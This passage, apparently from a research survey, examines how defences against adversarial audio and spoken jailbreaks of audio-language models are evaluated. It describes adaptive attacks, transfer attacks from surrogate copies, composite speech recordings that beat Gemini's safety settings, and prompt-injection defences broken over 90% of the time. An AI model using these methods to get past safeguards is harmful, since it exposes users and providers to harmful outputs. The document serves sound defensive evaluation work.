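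The loss therefore didn't measure the attack's success. On at least 26 of the 80 recordings, if that was the number, the attack reached its stated goal and the model still gave no harmful answer. A better attack should start with those recordings. Its loss would have to cover the later reasoning and the final answer, and the evaluator should check that a lower loss goes with more harmful answers. Rebellion has been tested against an attack on its own weights, but not against one designed around the way it recovers.

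Harmful answers to a fixed set of rephrased requests fell from 50.56% to 0%. The requests were written before the training, so nobody searched for wordings that work on Rebellion. Accuracy on mathematics and biology questions did not fall. The paper gives no refusal rate for harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a model with this training would be most likely to refuse by mistake.

### Which attacker to assume

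Peri and colleagues give practical reasons for their two threat models. A white-box attacker could use a public model or build one. An attacker who can only use a company's online interface has no gradients, so for this case they tested transferred attacks. They left out attacks that estimate gradients from queries because these need many runs of a large model and companies may limit each user's queries.

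In their tests, attacks transferred between their own four models succeeded at most 19.5% of the time. This is useful evidence about a service with private weights if the attacker can't build a closer copy of its model. Having a closer copy made a large difference in attacks on the fine-tuned Whisper models. Leaving out query attacks is reasonable only if the service enforces a low limit on queries.

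Djanibekov and colleagues argue that testing transferred attacks was unnecessary because their defence had already survived a stronger attacker, one who can backpropagate through the model. That would hold if the attacker had optimised as well as possible against the patched system, but their attacker used the unpatched model's weights and ignored the patching.

Three of the four defences run alongside the model and leave its weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads Qwen2-Audio can leave out the noise, the patching or the defensive perturbation, so these methods can only protect a system that someone else runs, such as an online service. An attacker can still download the same public weights and read how the defence works, but may not know the random noise draws or, for ALMGuard, the exact perturbation.

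Keeping ALMGuard's perturbation secret might help, but a developer would have to test whether it does. The code is public, and Jin and colleagues found that the best mel bands overlapped strongly across their four models. An attacker could compute several defensive perturbations and optimise a recording to work against all of them. If such recordings failed on the real service, secrecy would be a reasonable part of the defence. No such test appears to have been published.

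Rebellion changes the model's weights, so a company could keep the new weights private. The training starts from a public model and uses only 3,000 examples, so a close copy is easy to train. An evaluation for that setting should attack such copies and play the resulting recordings to the private model.

Keeping a model's weights private does not stop attacks that need no gradients. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* combines harmful and harmless speech in one recording, using overlapping voices, dialogues and background sounds. These recordings succeeded 66% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety settings fully on. ALMGuard helps little against jailbreaks that depend on wording. It lowered the average success rate of spoken persuasive requests from 41.2% to 36.0%. For a company with private weights, this weakness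 may be more urgent than the one found by the adaptive attack.

Newer work compares defences on shared tests. *AEGIS* (2026) compares its method on Qwen2-Audio with ALMGuard, *SARSteer* (which steers the model's activations towards refusal) and two defences that need training. In its harder setting, *AEGIS* leaves one benchmark out of the training data and tests on it. This is a good check of whether a defence works on jailbreaks that its developers didn't prepare for, but it doesn't include attacks adapted to the defence, which could change the ranking.

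## What an evaluation report should state

Comparisons like the one in *AEGIS* can rank defences fairly only if the evaluators tried equally hard to break each one. To judge that, a reader needs to know what the attacker could do, how the attack ran and how the evaluators counted success. Researchers have published general standards for such reports, mostly for images or text. Most of the advice also applies to audio, but audio reports need some extra items, and reports on spoken jailbreaks need a few more.

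### The 2019 checklist

The best-known standard is the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. They included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations it would have exposed. The table lists the main items. Its last column adapts them to audio and is not part of the checklist.

| Item | What it guards against | Change for audio |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model with goal, knowledge and budget | Claims that no experiment can refute | Give the budget on the waveform, even if the attack ran on a spectrogram |
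| Attack on the complete system | Attacks that bypass part of the defence | Include resampling, silence removal and normal decoding |
| Transferred and gradient-free attacks | Masked gradients | Transfer from a model with the same encoder |
| Attack with the random draw fixed | Blaming randomness for a faulty attack | Fix the noise, cluster centres or cut point |
| Results up to an unlimited budget | Attacks that don't work | For transcripts, check that the target phrase always appears |
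| Clean accuracy, and false alarms for detectors | Robustness gained through errors on ordinary input | Clean up text the same way for every WER |
| Code and trained models | Mistakes that nobody can find | Release the attack recordings too |

The report should state how the attack performs when the defense's random draws are fixed. This test takes little effort but is easy to overlook. The attack should succeed under these conditions. If it fails, the evaluators should repair it before testing the defense with randomness on.

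Carlini and colleagues say defenders may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Fresh random noise meets both conditions. ALMGuard's fixed perturbation is easy to replace, but its resistance to extraction through queries remains untested.

Releasing code saves other researchers a lot of work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the 2018 image defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. For audio, the SpeakerGuard release is a good example. Chen and colleagues published the recordings from their adaptive attacks, so anyone can replay them without rerunning the attacks. The folder names give the attack, the budget, the number of random draws and the defence's settings.

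Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as a test to pass, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not.

### AutoAttack

A checklist leaves the tuning to the evaluators, who are often the people who built the defence. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, has fixed settings instead. It runs four attacks:

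1. A version of PGD that starts with a step of 2ε and halves it whenever progress stalls, returning to the best point so far.
2. The same search with a different loss, given below.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack, a random search that makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The second attack is there because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident model, where its gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The replacement loss is

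$$\frac{w - s}{q_1 - q_3}$$

where s is the score of the correct class, w is the highest score of any wrong class, and q₁ and q₃ are the largest and third-largest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged. One image model kept 89% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 image models without randomness, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. No one had adapted the attack to any of those models, so it is a useful minimum test.

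An audio version would need several changes. The loss above requires at least three classes, so it doesn't work for a voice login that only accepts or rejects. A transcript has no single correct class, so an attack on a speech recogniser needs a loss over the whole sequence. Square Attack changes square patches of an image, so for audio it would have to change stretches of time instead.

For random defences, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients per step and scores the result over five runs. The random speaker-recognition defences needed far more than 20 draws before results settled, so stopping at 20 would overstate their robustness. AutoAttack has no substitute gradient for codecs or discrete tokens, so evaluators have to build one for each defence.

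### Scoring each input against its worst attack

Both standards recommend running different kinds of attack and combining the results input by input. This example uses 100 invented clips.

| Number of clips | Under attack A | Under attack B | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 30 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 30 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
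| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **30%** |

An evaluator who reports the better attack's result would give 60%, twice the share of clips that survived both. In general, let c be 1 if the model is correct on clip i under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_{a,i} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{a,i}$$

An evaluation report should state the model's accuracy against all the attacks combined, counting a clip as correct only if every attack fails on it. This figure is lower than the lowest accuracy under any single attack, unless one attack succeeds on every clip that any of the others succeeds on. The gap is often small in practice. For one image model, AutoAttack's four attacks left accuracies of 40%, 32%, 79% and 20% separately, and 18.5% combined. Calculating the gap requires the results for each input, which are easy to publish as a spreadsheet.

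Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* that standard adversarial training left a genre classifier with 33% accuracy in the worst case over several attacks, compared with 80.5% on clean music.

For transcription, the evaluator should keep the attack that causes the most word errors in each recording, then divide the total errors by the total number of words. If the defence is random, picking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the damage, so the evaluator should choose the attack for each recording with one set of random draws and score it with new ones.

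### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for text models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model is working on. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

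Many of the original tests reused fixed collections of old attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had an attack success rate of 2% on such a collection and 96% under a search designed to beat the model. Nasr and colleagues say training on precomputed attacks fails in this way, and that only training which optimises new attacks as the model learns has given meaningful robustness. An audio report should therefore state which kind of training it used. Alexos and colleagues trained their speech language model on new attacks generated during training, while the ROSETok tokeniser was fine-tuned on a fixed set of altered recordings.

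Knowledge of the defence also raised the attack success rate. MELON runs a model twice, the second time without the user's request, and looks for actions that occur in both runs. A search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used information about how it worked succeeded 95%.

The study used attacks based on gradients, reinforcement learning and automated search, as well as a competition with more than 500 people. On a subset of the tests, the people collectively broke every case and the automated search broke 69%, so the search missed attacks that existed. Because hundreds of people were trying, this doesn't establish that one person beats one program.

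The advice about gradients needs to change for audio. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable on text, which consists of separate tokens, but PGD works much better on waveforms because they can change by tiny amounts. An audio-language model also responds to the words and how someone says them, so its evaluators should run a gradient attack on the sound, search over wording and speaking style, and have people try to break the model by talking to it.

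Nasr and colleagues also reject defences that only make attacks take longer. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics cards is not secure. By that standard, the extra computation needed to attack random feature clustering doesn't count as protection.

### Shared benchmarks

Image researchers have a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), built around AutoAttack. It sets the same budget for every model on a dataset. The maintainers rerun the attacks themselves, and each entry also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for that model.

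RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that these features usually make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack tests them reliably. The same rules would exclude rounding, added noise, feature clustering and AudioPure. An audio leaderboard could start with adversarially trained models that have usable gradients, and require a separate adaptive attack for everything else.

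No such leaderboard for audio defences appears to exist. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It tests speech recognisers on 114 kinds of difficult audio, including accents, echoes and background noise. Its adversarial part uses two white-box attacks at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB, one optimised for each recording and one that works across many recordings. It reports how far WER rises above its value on clean speech.

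Shah and colleagues released most of their altered recordings but not the adversarial ones, because users must compute those separately for each recogniser. This avoids testing a defended model on attacks computed for another model. However, the benchmark's PGD attack is general, so testing a defence that rounds or randomises the sound would require an attack adapted to that defence.

Olivier and Raj provide an open package of several attacks on speech recognisers, which is a more flexible starting point. They found that the ranking of models changed with the attack, so they recommend testing new defences with several attacks and new attacks on several models.

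Benchmarks for spoken jailbreaks mostly consist of fixed harmful prompts. Feng and colleagues surveyed these benchmarks and call for tests that use adaptive attacks on the audio instead.

### Describing the perturbation

A report should first state the amplitude scale, because the same perturbation limit can have a very different numerical value on another scale. The table converts four limits used in earlier tests. The SNR values apply to speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06 and a perturbation that reaches the limit at every sample.

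| Limit, −1 to 1 scale | Limit, 16-bit units | SNR | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 66 | 29.5 dB | Speaker recognisers |
| 0.015 | 500 | 11.9 dB | WaveGuard's first adaptive test |
| 0.020 | 655 | 9.5 dB | The universal attack on Qwen2-Audio's encoder |
| 0.050 | 1,638 | 1.6 dB | Activation patching |

Hussain and colleagues call a limit of 500 units "fairly perceptible", while the paper on the encoder attack calls its larger limit imperceptible. Putting both limits on one scale makes the disagreement obvious.

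A report should also give the measured SNR, because many perturbations stay below their limit. It should state the formula used, because papers calculate SNR differently. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks, Eisenhofer and colleagues average over short segments, and most others use the whole clip. A misprint in Olivier and Raj's formula puts the factor of 20 inside the logarithm, although the budget they derive from the formula is correct.

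Saving a recording as 16-bit audio can alter a very quiet attack. One 16-bit step is about 0.00003 on the −1 to 1 scale, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. At an SNR of 68 dB, the quietest average in the SpeechGuard tests, a perturbation of speech at the level above has a root-mean-square size of 0.8 steps, so rounding would alter it considerably. Evaluators should save each adversarial recording, reload it and score that version.

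Louder attacks can survive much coarser rounding. *PhantomSound* (2023) attacked commercial speech services and then rounded the recordings to multiples of 256, 512 and 1,024 units. The rounding reduced the attack's success only against IBM's service, to 73%, 61% and 47% respectively.

No numerical measure can replace a listening test. Liu and colleagues asked 200 volunteers to compare original and altered music. The rank correlation between SNR and the volunteers' judgements was only 0.18 for ratings and 0.26 for choices between pairs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best existing measure reached 0.44. Some of the alterations changed pitch or speed, and even slight changes of this kind can lower SNR sharply, so SNR may match listeners' judgements better when the only alteration is added noise.

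Claims that an attack is inaudible should also be checked with listeners. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested examples built to survive playback, with the noise hidden under louder sounds. Listeners judged them different from clean audio in 71% of comparisons. Hiding the noise reduced the distortion they heard, but most of the examples were still perceptible.

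The report should state how many people listened, what equipment they used, what question they answered and whether they could hear the original. In MUSHRA, the standard listening-test format that Eisenhofer and colleagues used, listeners can hear the original.

### Random draws, retries and playback

For a randomised defence, the report should state how many random draws the attack averaged at each gradient step and include a curve showing where more draws stop improving the attack. It should also state how many fresh draws the evaluators used to score the finished recordings.

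An attacker who is allowed more attempts may need a smaller perturbation. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) played adversarial recordings over a loudspeaker and a radio. Every combination of recording and target phrase could reach 100% success, but much quieter perturbations were enough for 50%. An attacker who can try twice might prefer the quieter perturbation. A report should give the success rate after one attempt and after the largest number of attempts the real system allows, and state whether the attacker repeats one recording or makes a new one each time.

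Finally, the report should state whether the recordings went into the model directly as files or were played over the air. Carlini and Wagner assumed direct input. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* reports results for both, which is more informative. The researchers played their attacks outdoors and in a car, then recorded them with a studio microphone and an iPhone 16 Pro.

The playback results depended on the target model. On the encoders that the study attacked directly, PGD with a larger budget remained strong after playback. On another model, whose encoder the study had not attacked, PGD succeeded on 1.25% to 11.8% of the iPhone recordings, and the study's own attack succeeded on 18% to 19%. A report should state the room, loudspeaker, microphone and target model with each playback result. An attack's failure over the air is no evidence that the model would resist the same attack sent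 as a file.

### Extra items for jailbreak tests

Jailbreak results depend on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the successful jailbreaks, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were jailbreaks. It would therefore overstate the number of successes by about 17%. Three general language models caught between 6% and 65% of the successful jailbreaks.

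The paper recommends reporting both rates and correcting the attack success rate for false flags. Correcting only for false flags is not enough, because a judge that misses most jailbreaks can raise few false flags and still make a weak defence look strong. The labelled sample should also come from the defended model under the attack being tested, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' reliability varies with the model and the attack.

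In May 2026, Feng and colleagues compared VoiceShield, a filter that blocks suspicious recordings, with a defensive prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. They tested both defences on ten open audio-language models and compared attack success, refusals and delay. The number of requests used to measure each delay is in brackets.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
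| Average attack success | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Success of the strongest attack | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |
| Delay when every model refused | 2.8 s (59) | 2.0 s (87) | 2.4 s (100) |
| Delay when every model answered | 6.3 s (23) | 6.6 s (14) | 4.5 s (2) |

VoiceShield lowered average attack success by a third but barely affected the strongest attack, which tried up to 20 speaking styles per request. An attacker would choose that one. The average also includes plain harmful requests with no attack, which lowers it.

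Even without a defence, refusal rates on harmless requests differed widely between models. Attacks on MOSS-Audio-4B succeeded only 5.3% of the time on average, but the model also refused 56% of harmless requests. Attacks on Voxtral-Small succeeded 54% of the time, and it refused 1% of harmless requests.

Delay figures are easy to misread. VoiceShield appeared to speed up refusals because it blocked many requests before the model ran. The defensive prompt's average of 4.5 seconds for answered requests comes from only two requests. A fair comparison would measure the same harmless requests under every defence and count only those that received an answer.

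The report should also state how much delay the attack adds and how many queries it uses. The attack with 20 speaking styles took 75 seconds per request, compared with 3 seconds for a plain request. More than half of the 75 seconds was speech synthesis, which an attacker could do in advance.

Feng and colleagues checked their judge against human judgments and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.858 for jailbreaks and 0.813 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is good agreement, but kappa combines missed jailbreaks and false alarms in one number. The distinction matters when an attack gets many tries, because each try is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, independently on each try, 20 tries would produce at least one false success for about 18% of requests even if every response were safe.

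### An audit of the published cases

The table records the strongest test that each defence's developers reported, except for Whisper-small, where Liao and colleagues tested existing defences. "Direct" means the attacker optimised against the defended system. The last column shows whether another team retested the defence and whether its attack was adaptive. Limits without a unit are on the −1 to 1 scale. A question mark marks an unconfirmed detail.

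Thirteen of the 15 cases include a direct attack, but independent testing is less common. Other teams appear to have run adaptive attacks on only three of the defences, and for two of those they used a different model or task.

| Case | Attack | Random draws averaged | Budget | Inputs | Code released | Independent retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecs and rounding, Chen and colleagues | Direct | Not random | 0.002 | 1,000 | Yes | Rounding only, not adaptive |
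| Feature clustering with adversarial training, Chen and colleagues | Direct | 275 per step | 0.002 | 1,000 | Yes, without the trained model | None known |
| AudioPure, Wu and colleagues | Direct | In a separate test | 0.002; L2 norm of 0.253 | Not reported | ? | Adaptive, on speaker verification |
| Temporal dependency, Yang and colleagues | Direct | Several cut points | Median of 46 units in the retest | 50 per dataset | Not the attack code | Adaptive |
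| WaveGuard, Hussain and colleagues | Direct | Attacker knew the noise | 500 to 4,000 units | 100 | ? | Not adaptive |
| Dompteur, Eisenhofer and colleagues | Direct | Not random | No limit, SNR reported | 50 | Yes, with models | None known |
| Whisper-small, Liao and colleagues | Transferred | Not random | 0.02 | 999 | ? | None known |
| Whisper-medium, Nafez and colleagues | Direct | Not random | SNR of 27 dB | ? | ? | None known |
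| Bird-sound models, Heinrich and colleagues | Direct | Not random | 0.001 to 0.2 on the spectrogram | Seven datasets | ? | None known |
| Speech encoders, Mousavi and colleagues | Direct | Not random | SNR of 30 dB | ? | ? | None known |
| Speech language models, Alexos and colleagues | Direct | Not random | No limit | 66 | None mentioned | None known |
| Added noise, Peri and colleagues | Direct | None mentioned | No limit, up to 100 steps | About 176 | ? | Adaptive, on another model |
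| Activation patching, Djanibekov and colleagues | Transferred | Not random | 0.05 | 738 | ? | None known |
| ALMGuard, Jin and colleagues | Direct | Not random | ? | ? | Yes | Not adaptive |
| Rebellion, Huang and colleagues | Direct | Not random | Up to 12.5 s of attack sound | About 80 | ? | None known |
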